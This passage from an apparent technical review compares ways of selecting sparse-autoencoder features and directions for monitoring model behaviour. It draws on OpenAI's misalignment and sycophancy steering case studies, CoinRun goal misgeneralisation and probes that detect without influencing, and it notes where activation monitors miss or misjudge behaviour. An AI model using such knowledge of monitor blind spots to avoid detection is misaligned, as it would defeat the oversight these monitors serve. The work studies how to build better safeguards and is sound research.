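Pairing removes features that score equally on both completions. If a latent for English grammar scores 0.30 on both, its difference is zero. If a latent for hostility scores 0.15 on the bad completion and 0.02 on the good one, its difference is 0.13. Pairing does not remove other features that consistently differ between the two groups. If the bad completions are usually ruder, latents for rudeness will rank highly, whether or not the team wanted to monitor rudeness. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also recommend using completions sampled from the model itself, because the aim is to find what caused its behaviour and it might never write text taken from another source.

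Averaging over tokens favours latents with a small, steady effect over latents with a large, brief one. In a prompt of 200 tokens, a latent that scores 2 on one token and 0 on the rest averages 0.01, while one that scores 0.02 on every token averages 0.02. When tokens in matching positions don't play the same role, Marks and colleagues sum the scores over tokens before averaging over examples, so a longer prompt can carry more weight. Scores with opposite signs can also cancel, so a latent that scores 0.3 on half the pairs and −0.3 on the other half averages zero. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging to keep such components. An alarm with fixed weights may be better without them, because their readings would point towards the behaviour in some cases and away from it in others.

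The choice of *k* is mostly practical, because the ranking has no clear point where the important latents end. Keeping 100 latents out of 2 million, for example, selects 0.005% of them. An alternative is to keep every feature that scores above a threshold, so the number of features varies from case to case. In one grammar task, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the annotation manageable, which left 86 components.

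### Where the straight line fails

Dupre la Tour and Mossing caution that the estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the current reading and the average. Their example is the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Suppose the completion's probability is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* is the latent's reading. If the reading is 6 and its average is 0, removing the latent lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, and the exact Δ*L* is 0.691. But the slope of the loss at 6 is only −0.0025, so the attribution is 0.015. This latent would rank below all three in the earlier table, even though removing it has more than four times the effect estimated for A.

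Kramár and colleagues found the same problem inside real networks. Attention weights, which set how much one token draws on another, follow a curve of this shape when only one of their inputs varies. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, many components that feed these weights had large effects but low attribution ranks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that a small attention weight α leaves the flat part of the curve and becomes large only once its input score changes by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

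Estimates can also be wrong when a feature has large effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a feature raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer blocked.

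Integrated gradients deals with the sigmoid by measuring the slope at several points between the baseline and the current reading and using the average:

attribution = −(*x* − *x̄*) × (average slope from *x̄* to *x*)

In the example, the slopes at readings of 1, 3 and 5 are −0.269, −0.047 and −0.007. Multiplying their average by −6 gives 0.646, close to the exact 0.691, and using six evenly spaced points gives 0.680. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method for inputs such as pixels in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value. They also suggest checking that the attributions add up to the total change in the output. This check works for SAE latents only if their contributions, together with the SAE's error, add up to the full activations, and the overlapping projections *h · d* do not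 add up this way.

The compute required depends on how many features move at once. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate that ten steps for each attention head separately would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion or more parameters. Moving SAE latents separately would make little sense, because a single forward pass is enough to ablate one latent and measure its effect exactly. The method saves time only if all the latents in a layer move together, so that each gradient serves all of them. Ten steps then take about ten times as much compute as ordinary attribution for that layer. Marks and colleagues, who use ten steps, note that the compute also grows with the number of layers they have to process one after another.

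A latent's score means something different when the latents are moved together rather than one at a time. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two latents is on, and both are on. Removing one doesn't change the output, so its exact individual effect is zero, and so is its gradient. Moving both from off to on together gives each a score of 0.5. The joint score is probably more useful to a team choosing what to monitor, because selecting by it keeps redundant features, like the CoinRun agent's several ways of detecting buzzsaws.

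For single SAE latents, the simple estimate usually seems good enough. The largest part of the error is typically ½*L*″(*x*)(*x* − *x̄*)², where *L*″ measures how sharply the loss curves, so halving the distance between *x* and *x̄* cuts the error to about a quarter. Removing one latent is usually a small change. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 42% from replacing all of a layer's activations at one position, and 5% from replacing the output of one attention head. For about 2,500 SAE latents in each of two layers, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. A few latents with large effects could account for much of that correlation, so it is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate for latents with small effects.

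Guo and colleagues tested four models and found that when an ablation had an effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91% to 97% of cases. When they steered along a latent's direction by five times its highest observed activation, the estimate became unreliable for most latents. Marks and colleagues found that the estimates were accurate for most SAE latents but too low in the earliest layers. Estimates for other kinds of component can be much less accurate. When *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored connections between components, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. These tests mostly used short answers, so it is somewhat uncertain how accurate the scores are for whole completions.

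Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution to shortlist latents, then measuring the effect of each shortlisted latent exactly. For 100 latents and 70 completions, these measurements take 7,000 forward passes. They remove latents whose attribution scores were too high but can't recover those whose scores were too low, so Kramár and colleagues also test random groups of the remaining latents to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

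*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measures the effects of a sample of components exactly, then shifts all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B's neurons, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. But adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order, so this helps less with choosing features than with estimating their effects. The paper's other version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts, which can change the order.

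### Behaviour that nobody has sampled

Every version of the procedure needs a specified output and examples in which the behaviour occurs. Without a bad completion, there is no loss to differentiate and so no way to rank features. Collecting examples can be hard even when the behaviour is known. If a model shows it once in 10,000 completions, finding 35 examples takes about 350,000 samples, and graders have to recognise it each time. If they miss the subtle cases, the ranking will be based only on the obvious ones.

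A team could write the bad completion itself and compute the gradients for that. The scores would show which latents on the prompt make that text more likely, but they wouldn't explain why the model chose it, because the model didn't write it. A latent that becomes active only in the situation that triggers the behaviour, like latent B in the earlier example, would also stay near its average on ordinary prompts, so its score would be close to zero.

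Attribution needs examples of the behavior being monitored, which limits its use in a goal monitor. In CoinRun, the training levels contain no examples of the agent ignoring a coin. Moving the coin produces them, but a researcher who moves the coin already suspects what might go wrong. A person choosing features by hand doesn't need such examples and can pick a feature for deception before any model has deceived anyone, although the pick may fail, as it did in *The Secret Agenda*.

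Marks and colleagues partly relax the requirement. They use a clustering method to find thousands of behaviours automatically, then run attribution on each. Researchers don't have to name the behaviours in advance, but the model still has to exhibit them on the text the researchers supply.

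## Which selection method finds the features that matter?

A team that has examples of the behaviour it worries about can compare attribution with other ways of choosing features. The closest existing experiments mostly test steering or repair, and very few test detection, which monitoring requires.

### Steering two misaligned models

OpenAI researchers had previously looked for the causes of misalignment by comparing a model before and after the training that misaligned it. They kept the SAE latents whose activations differed most between the two versions, then steered with each one to see which affected behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the latents with the largest differences need not cause the behaviour, so the shortlist can miss latents that do. They therefore compared the top 100 latents by activation difference with the top 100 by attribution difference in both case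 studies.

Steering with one latent at a time tested whether turning it down in the misaligned model reduced the bad behaviour, and whether turning it up in a separate, well-behaved model produced it. In both case studies and in both directions, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour than the other list did, and its latents had a larger average effect. The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also produced the behaviour more strongly than any other latent in either list, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable agreement with the user by 40% in the second.

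This result is about steering, and the test suits attribution because the two measure very similar things. Attribution estimates how the output would change without a latent, and steering measures how the output changes when the latent is turned down. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the result unsurprising. A latent that merely accompanied the misbehaviour would fail both steering tests, though it might still be good for detecting it.

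The two lists also came from different comparisons. Attribution compared good and bad completions from one model, whereas the activation ranking compared two models. Training on bad health information presumably changed more than the first model's alignment, and comparing two models picks up all of those changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse when the training is broader. Measuring how much the gradients contributed would also require ranking latents by their activations on the same good and bad completions. The case studies are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's new procedure finds more influential latents than its old one, but weaker evidence that attribution beats activation differences in general. The case studies also can't show whether a person would have done better, because nobody picked either list by hand.

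### Attribution proposes and a person decides

If two classifiers give the same answer on every input a team has, but one of them relies on a shortcut, the team can't tell them apart by testing and has to look inside them. Marks and colleagues built a small version of this problem from short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every label right by recognising either the profession or the gender. Most methods for removing a shortcut need labelled examples in which the shortcut and the right answer disagree, such as biographies of male nurses, but Marks and colleagues chose to work without any.

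They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. On a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. They then applied a procedure called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. Use attribution to find the SAE latents that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. This gave 67.
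2. Have a person inspect each latent, using the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most when it is ablated, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including latents that promote female-associated language.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biographies with those latents still at zero.

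The table gives the results on the balanced set as percentages. The predictions of a classifier that did not use gender would match gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
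| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining came very close to the accuracy of training on balanced data. The shortlist mattered, because removing the same number of random latents left worst-group accuracy at 24.4%. The human judgement also seems to have been good. The method in the fifth row also removes 55 of the 67 latents, but it chooses those that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, which requires labels the person didn't have. SHIFT matched that method's overall accuracy and had much higher worst-group accuracy.

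That comparison is narrow because any two selections of 55 latents from the same 67 share at least 43, so at most 12 of the person's choices could differ from those based on the labels. The baselines also don't include removing all 67, which would show how much it mattered that the person kept some.

The concept bottleneck is the baseline closest to choosing features by hand. It trains a classifier that can use only how closely the model's activations match a list of concept vectors. It did worse than SHIFT on Pythia. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 50.0% for SHIFT before retraining and 92.9% after. Removing the latents had evidently damaged the classifier, and retraining repaired it without bringing back the gender shortcut. This kind of damage wouldn't affect a monitor, because a monitor reads features without removing them.

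SHIFT also depended on features that a person can interpret. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Removing neurons worked poorly even when gender labels guided the choice, because the neurons that encoded gender also encoded profession.

The experiment uses attribution and human judgement together to repair a classifier. Attribution alone would not have been enough, because a latent for nursing and a latent for female pronouns both help to produce the right label on the training biographies, and their scores don't show which one the designers intended the classifier to use. Without attribution, a person would have had far too many latents to review, because Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs for three components of every layer, each with 64 times as many latents as the component has activations.

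Gender was an easy case for the person, though, because the example texts came from The Pile, a large general collection where female pronouns appear in many passages that have nothing to do with nurses. CoinRun would be harder, because frames from the training levels would never show the coin without the end wall. A language model that has learned to say what people believe rather than what is true would be harder still. Latents for "true" and "widely believed" would be active on nearly all the same sentences, so a person reading the top examples might not know which to remove.

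### Replacing the person

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five texts that most activated each latent and the five tokens it most promoted, and asked it to rate from 0 to 4 how strongly the latent related to each concept. They checked the ratings against 60 examples they had labelled themselves. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They had used the same examples to improve the prompt, so agreement on new latents could be lower. The model tended to give a 0 to latents that were related to the concept, so they counted any score of 1 or more as related.

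Their test measures how much of the possible repair an SAE achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept − accuracy before)

By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86 on Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues computed scores for many SAEs with and without the language model's filter, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. This suggests that the filter isn't needed for ranking SAEs. It is little evidence about whether the filter picks the right latents, because two different selections could rank the SAEs in the same order.

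They also tried a version with no judge. It trains a separate probe to recognise gender, then removes the latents with the highest attribution scores for that probe. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, adopted this version to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. It reports that both people and a language model found the selected latents interpretable and well matched to the concept. But training the gender probe requires gender labels, so someone must already know what the shortcut is, and attribution only finds the latents for it. SHIFT's main attraction was that nobody had to know the shortcut in advance.

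The same benchmark chooses latents differently for detection. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), its sparse-probing test picks the few latents most informative about a label, using statistics computed separately for each latent, and fits a small classifier to them. This selection method doesn't test whether the model uses those latents.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether a language model's judgement could improve SAE-based probes, which did badly when the test data differed from the training data. One possible reason was that the probes relied on spurious latents. The researchers had o1, an OpenAI model, rank the latents by relevance, with spurious ones lower, and then built probes from only the top one to eight. This should have helped if spurious latents were the problem, but the results indicated that they weren't the main cause. In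 one case, the probe failed because the latent itself stopped tracking its concept on the new data, which removing irrelevant latents from the shortlist can't fix.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied this shortcut in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. Half of their 1,152 training X-rays showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain perfectly predicted the disease. Ordinary training on these X-rays gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. The same kind of classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, so the task was hard even without the shortcut.

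To find the shortcut, the researchers trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the activations of an existing X-ray model and kept the 120 whose peak activation best separated the two classes. This is activation-difference selection, which doesn't measure whether the classifier uses a latent. It also can't distinguish the drain from the disease, because the two always occur together in the training images.

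Claude Opus 5.5 made that distinction by scoring each latent out of 10, based on five X-rays with the most active regions highlighted. One prompt explained the drain shortcut and asked for tubes, drains, catheters and lines, and 24 latents scored at least 8. The other asked for any cue that isn't itself evidence of pneumothorax, and 38 latents scored at least 8, including 18 of the first 24. The second prompt didn't mention drains, but it gave a big hint by listing medical devices as an example of a spurious cue.

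Fel and colleagues then compared directions built from these latents with one built from drain labels. For the labelled direction, they took 600 X-rays, 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and computed the difference of means between those with a drain and those without. An automatic drain detector supplied the labels, so a person chose the concept but didn't have to mark every image. For the discovered directions, they scored the same 600 X-rays by how active the selected latents were. Within each diagnosis, they treated the top 40% as having the shortcut and the bottom 40% as lacking it, then computed the difference of means between these two groups.

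Finally, they retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on the chosen direction. In this experiment, they used attribution to measure that reliance but not to choose the features. Penalizing the direction from drain labels closed most of the gap to balanced training. Penalizing directions from discovered latents matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases, but only when the researchers used more than one dimension.

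The drain shortcut can take up several dimensions because drains vary in side, position and angle. After computing the first direction, Fel and colleagues paired X-rays that had the shortcut with ones that lacked it, and added the directions in which the differences between pairs varied most. Eight dimensions worked better than one. The eight-dimensional sets also contained 98% of the length of the labelled direction, whereas eight random dimensions out of 768 would contain about 10%. The discovered latents had therefore recovered almost all of the labelled direction, and much that was not in it.

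The extra dimensions make it hard to say which source of features was better. In the main comparison, the labelled direction had one dimension, while the discovered sets had whatever number worked best on the validation images. Eight dimensions also beat one when the pairs came from drain labels, so much of the discovered sets' advantage may come from the number of dimensions rather than from the latents. The extra dimensions might describe the drain more fully or capture other cues, such as image borders, and Fel and colleagues don't rule out either explanation.

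The test set is also small, with 25 patients per group. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and an accuracy near 56% has a standard error of about ten points. We can reasonably conclude that the discovered latents did about as well as balanced training, but not that they did better.

The procedure also relied on some knowledge of drains. It used drain labels to choose 600 X-rays with equal numbers in each group and to tune the settings for worst-group accuracy. The experiment shows that a language model's interpretation of SAE latents can replace drain labels when building a direction, but a hospital that had never thought about drains would have had more trouble reproducing it.

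Attribution might have produced a better shortlist than class separation did. For a linear classifier, Karvonen and colleagues' score is the difference in a latent's average activation between the classes, multiplied by the classifier's weight on that latent's direction. Including the weight would have excluded latents that differed between the classes but that the classifier ignored. Class separation leaves it out, so some of the 120 shortlisted latents may have had nothing to do with the classifier's mistakes.

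### Coins, walls and subgoals

The clearest attribution evidence about a misplaced goal comes from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected their agent's value estimate. The end wall had a large attribution both on the training levels and on levels where the coin had been moved, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws had a large attribution only occasionally. Attribution therefore gave some sign of the wrong goal on levels where the agent behaved perfectly. Because the agent produces a value estimate at every step, the researchers could compute attributions without an example of the agent missing a coin.

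Langosco and colleagues conclude from the maps that the wall appears more important than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps cover the value estimate, not the policy, which had learned something closer to "move right". Because the maps show only pixels, a team would still need to find the internal features that respond to the wall.

They also ignored whether each attribution was positive or negative, because the signs often made no sense. Buzzsaws, for instance, sometimes seemed to raise the value estimate. *Understanding RL Vision* suggests a reason. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every training level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. They would behave identically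 in training, but on a level where the wall appears without the coin, the value would rise in the first network and fall in the second.

A negative score for the wall would accurately describe the second network. A team that kept only features with positive scores would discard the wall, even though the second network relies on it as much as the first does. Selecting features by the absolute value of their scores avoids this, but the team still needs the sign to decide how the monitor should treat each feature.

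More recent work on goals uses attribution to build detectors directly. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026), an agent sets itself subgoals while playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with rare rewards. When the agent reaches a new or promising situation, the method uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the image contributed. Shapley values average a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. The method then trains a classifier on the important parts to recognise that subgoal later.

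In one example, the attribution highlighted what was distinctive about a new room but not the score or the number of lives left. In another, it highlighted the sword and the skulls the agent was about to attack. A classifier built this way also detected when the player had reached the target region in rooms with different layouts and enemies. Because the method detects subgoals using features found by attribution, it is closer to a goal monitor than any of the repair experiments. But the features are parts of the image, not activations, and the method itself defines the subgoals. Detecting that a subgoal has been completed also doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing it. The published examples illustrate the method but don't measure its features against ones chosen by hand.

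*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* starts from human concepts instead, such as which shape the agent selects. It measures each latent's precision, which is how often the concept applies to decisions where the latent is active. A latent can have high precision but be active on only a few easy cases, so the paper also checks how many of the concept's decisions the high-precision latents cover together. Unusually, its SAE has a second output trained to predict the agent's action scores from the latents, which encourages them to carry information relevant to behaviour before anyone selects them. That should help a person find useful latents by hand, although a latent that helps predict an action doesn't necessarily cause it.

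### What each method would have missed

Attribution's main advantage is that it finds influences nobody would have thought to list. The top latent in both OpenAI case studies responds most strongly to long political arguments, so a person looking for signs of misalignment would probably have passed over it. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a similar case, a CoinRun agent trained on only 100 levels. It completed 99.96% of those levels but only about 62% of new ones. The features that influenced the agent's value estimate focused on irrelevant background objects, apparently because it had memorised how long each level took. A person listing the features that ought to matter in CoinRun would have chosen coins, enemies and obstacles instead.

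Attribution is much less useful for finding the intended goal in a network that isn't pursuing it. When Marks and colleagues ran it on their profession classifier, 55 of the 67 latents it returned were irrelevant to profession. On Gemma-2-2B, 43 of 46 were irrelevant. Yet retraining the Gemma classifier on the same confounded biographies, with those 43 latents removed, raised its accuracy on profession to 95.0%. The model's activations contained plenty of information about profession that the original classifier had barely used, so attribution to that classifier was unlikely to find it. A person could have looked for it directly, starting with the concept of nursing. This favours attribution for building a shortcut monitor and starting from a named concept for building a goal monitor, at least when the network has already learned the shortcut.

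How narrowly someone defines the concept also affects which latents they find. In the X-ray experiment, the prompt about tubes kept six latents that the broader prompt didn't, while the broader prompt kept 20 that the tube prompt didn't. The broader prompt's list included latents for heart-monitor leads, printed text at the top of the image and black padding at the bottom edge. A team that labelled only drains would have had no feature for any of these. The lists don't show whether the classifier relied on these features, but attribution could help to answer that.

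Using both methods still leaves gaps. Researchers used attribution to find a buzzsaw feature in a CoinRun agent and labelled it by hand, and it passed an ablation test. They then edited the agent to erase the feature, and briefly tried repeating the edit, but couldn't make the agent more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities. Around half of its ability to avoid buzzsaws therefore depended on something that neither the attribution nor the researchers had found.

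## Is a feature that influences a behaviour also a good detector of it?

Attribution selects features for their influence on a behaviour, but an influential feature may not distinguish the cases a monitor should flag from those it should ignore. For example, a model might misbehave only when two latents, A and B, are both active, while A is also active in half of all harmless cases. Removing A would prevent the misbehaviour every time, but a monitor that flagged every case with A active would also flag half of the harmless ones, giving it an AUROC of 0.75.

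The opposite can happen too. A feature can detect a behaviour perfectly and have no influence on it.

### Prediction without influence

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two activations, which always have the same value. The output equals the second activation. Changing only the first wouldn't change the output, because nothing later in the network uses it. Yet a probe that reads only the first activation predicts the output perfectly. The probe's slope is 1, which wrongly suggests that raising the first activation by one unit would raise the output by one unit.

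Collecting more data wouldn't reveal the mistake if the two activations are always equal. Suppose they are (1, 1) on one input and (3, 3) on another, with outputs of 1 and 3. The output could be the first activation, the second, their average, or five times the first minus four times the second. All four rules fit both inputs exactly, and they agree on any other input where the activations are equal. But raising only the first activation by one unit would change the output by 1, 0, 0.5 or 5, respectively.

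Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Data from ordinary prompts can show how the output varies only along directions in which the activations vary from prompt to prompt. If an intervention pushes the activations outside those directions, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The result applies to every statistic that uses only activations and outputs, including correlations, differences between class averages and probe coefficients. It assumes that nothing else is known about how the network computes its output. However, a team with access to the network can use a backward pass to calculate the output's slope along the directions that the prompts don't cover.

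The problem is severe in small samples. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts. Eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, so the same edit might fall mostly within them.

### Why a probe misjudges an intervention

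The paper also splits the gap between a probe's prediction and the gradient's into exactly three parts. The table gives one small example of each. The last column adds the exact average change, which is easy to calculate in such simple cases.

| Source of the gap | Example | Probe | Gradient | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output curves between prompts | *x* is −1 or 1, the output is *x*³, and the edit adds 1 to *x* | 1 | 3 | 4 |
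| The probe's feature moves together with others | Two equal activations, the output is the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The edit is larger where the network is more sensitive | *x* is 0 or 2, the output is *x*²/4, and the edit sets *x* to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the probe fits a straight line between the two prompts, but the curve is steeper than that line at both prompts. The second row is the two-activation network again. The third row can arise only when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in ablation. The probe multiplies the average edit by one slope, whereas the gradient method multiplies each prompt's edit by that prompt's own slope and then averages the results.

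The third example also shows that the gradient can be wrong, because the probe gives the exact effect there and the gradient gives twice that. The theory takes the first-order effect as its target and explains why a probe departs from it. An experiment is needed to test whether that target matches the real effect of an edit.

Guo and colleagues ran that experiment on four language models, each with an SAE at one layer. They used tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. For latents that a statistical method had selected from activations and outputs, they compared the probe's predictions with the gradient's on held-out prompts.

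| Model | Latent–task pairs | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Gradient gets the sign right | Probe gets the sign right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

In the third column, which concerns steering, a share of 2.8% means that the probe's coefficient was about 36 times the first-order effect of moving the activations along the latent's direction. When the researchers steered by small amounts, using latents chosen for their large probe coefficients, the measured effects matched the attributions almost exactly.

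The last two columns cover ablations of single latents that had some effect. The probe's scores are well below the 50% that guessing would achieve because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe often predicted zero because it used only the final token, which explains part of its poor record. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the pairs had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction of roughly zero, nearly always because the latent was never active at the final token. Probes that averaged over positions avoided most of this problem, but they still overstated the effects overall.

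Attribution was also better for selecting latents to intervene on. Guo and colleagues used each method to select up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on prompts not used for selection. The attribution sets had larger average effects than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients for every model and task. In most cases, they also had larger effects than sets selected by differences between class averages.

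This is strong evidence against using activation statistics alone to choose features for steering or ablation, but much weaker evidence about monitors, because the comparisons measure effects on the output. The probes predicted the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the main experiments didn't test whether attribution-selected latents could detect a labelled concept. In the two-activation network, the probe would be a perfect monitor even though it is completely wrong about the intervention.

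### Ten perfect detectors in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured both how well latents in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, detect a behaviour and how much the same latents influence it. The test sentences were built like "When Mary and Tom went to the station, Tom gave a ring to", where the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

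Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the activations at the final token of 2,000 such sentences, which used 16 names. For each name, Munigety compared each latent's average activation when the name was the right answer with its average when the name was the repeated one. The main tests used the ten latents with the largest differences (activation-difference selection).

Munigety tested each of the ten features as a detector on 50 prompts in which its name was the answer and 200 in which its name didn't appear. The AUROC was 1.00 for every feature, and it stayed at 1.00 with unfamiliar places and objects and in rewordings like "After Mary and Tom arrived at the station, it was Tom who handed a ring to". But the test was easy. None of the negative prompts contained the name, so searching the text for it would also have scored 1.00. A harder test would have included prompts in which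 the name appeared but wasn't the answer.

The latents' influence was modest by comparison. Munigety measured the correct name's lead over the other name in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This lead averaged about 3.7 on ordinary prompts. Ablating a latent on prompts where its name was the answer reduced the lead by 0.89 on average. The model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly with 15 latents ablated at once, so it evidently had other ways of getting the answer.

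Rewording the prompts made the latents only 10–20% less active, but it cut the average effect of ablating them from 0.89 to 0.42. The effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08 for the Sid latent, but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for the Mary latent. Someone who had measured influence on the original wording would have been badly wrong about some latents' influence on the new wording, even though every latent still detected its name.

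Munigety also reports that the most selective latents had the least influence. Selectivity here is how many times more active a latent was when its name was the answer than when it was the repeated name. Across the ten latents, selectivity had a correlation of −0.56 with the ablation effect. The two most selective latents, for Sid and Eve, had the two smallest effects, but the least selective, for Dan, had the third smallest. If there were no real relationship, ten points would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 9% of the time. The measurements are also unstable, since Sid's latent had an effect of 0.34 in this analysis and 0.85 in the baseline for the rewording test. The data are a reasonable warning against assuming that the most selective latents matter most, but they don't establish that those latents matter least.

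Munigety tried eight names that hadn't been used to select the ten latents, and none of the ten was dominant for any of them. Three other latents were dominant instead, one of them for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. A monitor restricted to the original ten would have missed the dominant latent for all eight names. Adding only the latent shared by those four names wouldn't have fixed this, because the monitor couldn't have used it to tell Anna from Mark.

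The setting is small and artificial: one old model, one sentence template, 16 names, and a small SAE trained on that same template. Still, the study shows that a latent can be an excellent detector of something the model barely needs it for. The truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave similar evidence, since few of the latents it relied on were among those that most affected the model's answers. Munigety didn't select any latents by attribution, so we can't tell from that study whether attribution would have found better or worse detectors.

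### The direction that detects and the direction that corrects

The same distinction applies to directions built from labelled examples. Fel and colleagues distinguish the direction in which activations move when a concept changes from the direction that best reveals whether the concept is present. A difference of means estimates the first if the two groups of examples are otherwise balanced, while a probe is trained to find the second.

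The difference of means and the best probe direction can differ even in a layer with two activations. Suppose the first activation is a background signal (1 for water, 0 for land) plus the brightness of the image, and the second is the brightness alone. If brightness has the same average on both backgrounds, the difference of means is (1, 0). As a detector, this direction confuses bright land with dull water. A probe with direction (1, −1) subtracts the second activation from the first and recovers the background exactly.

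Suppose a team wants to stop a classifier from relying on the background, and does so by requiring that its score not change along the chosen direction. If the direction is (1, 0), the classifier's weight on the first activation has to be zero, so the background can't affect the score. The direction (1, −1) detects the background perfectly, but it only requires the two weights to be equal. A classifier that adds the two activations meets this requirement, and its score still contains the full background signal.

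In general, the best linear detector points along Σ⁻¹*d*, where *d* is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how they vary together. This direction differs from *d* because it cancels variation from other sources. The two directions are the same if the activations vary equally in every direction.

Fel and colleagues tested the distinction on their own version of Waterbirds, in which bird and background matched in all 2,066 training images. They froze an image model, DINOv2, and trained only a small classifier on its activations, with a penalty for relying on a chosen background direction. Penalising the least-squares detector gave a worst-group accuracy of about 61% with a linear classifier and 63% with a nonlinear one. Penalising an ordinary logistic probe worked better, and penalising the difference of means worked better still, about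 as well as a broad range of other directions. In separate runs, also on frozen activations, they estimated the difference of means from the same birds pasted onto both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was then above 95% with a linear classifier and above 94% with a nonlinear one.

These figures measure how well each direction corrects a classifier, so they aren't evidence that the probe is a poor detector. The difference of means was also a good detector here. In runs where Fel and colleagues also trained the image model, the direction they had computed beforehand still detected the background with an AUROC near 1 under several of the penalties. When a concept is this easy to read from the activations, either direction may work as an alarm. The choice matters more when other things disturb the activations.

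They recommend using an SAE's encoder for detection, because it works like a probe, and its decoder for correction, because it works like a difference of means. The encoder computes how active each latent is, while the decoder holds the latents' directions, so a monitor should normally read the latents' activations rather than the projections *h · d*.

The frozen runs also show a limit of monitoring activations. The corrected classifiers and those trained without a penalty received exactly the same activations from DINOv2, so a monitor of those activations would give both the same score on every image. Yet the classifiers trained without a penalty relied on the background, and the corrected ones mostly didn't. Changing the monitor's features or weights couldn't fix this, because the classifiers differ only in how they use the activations.

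### Scoring activations or scoring influence

A monitor can instead measure influence on each case as it arises. For *k* chosen features, the two kinds of score are

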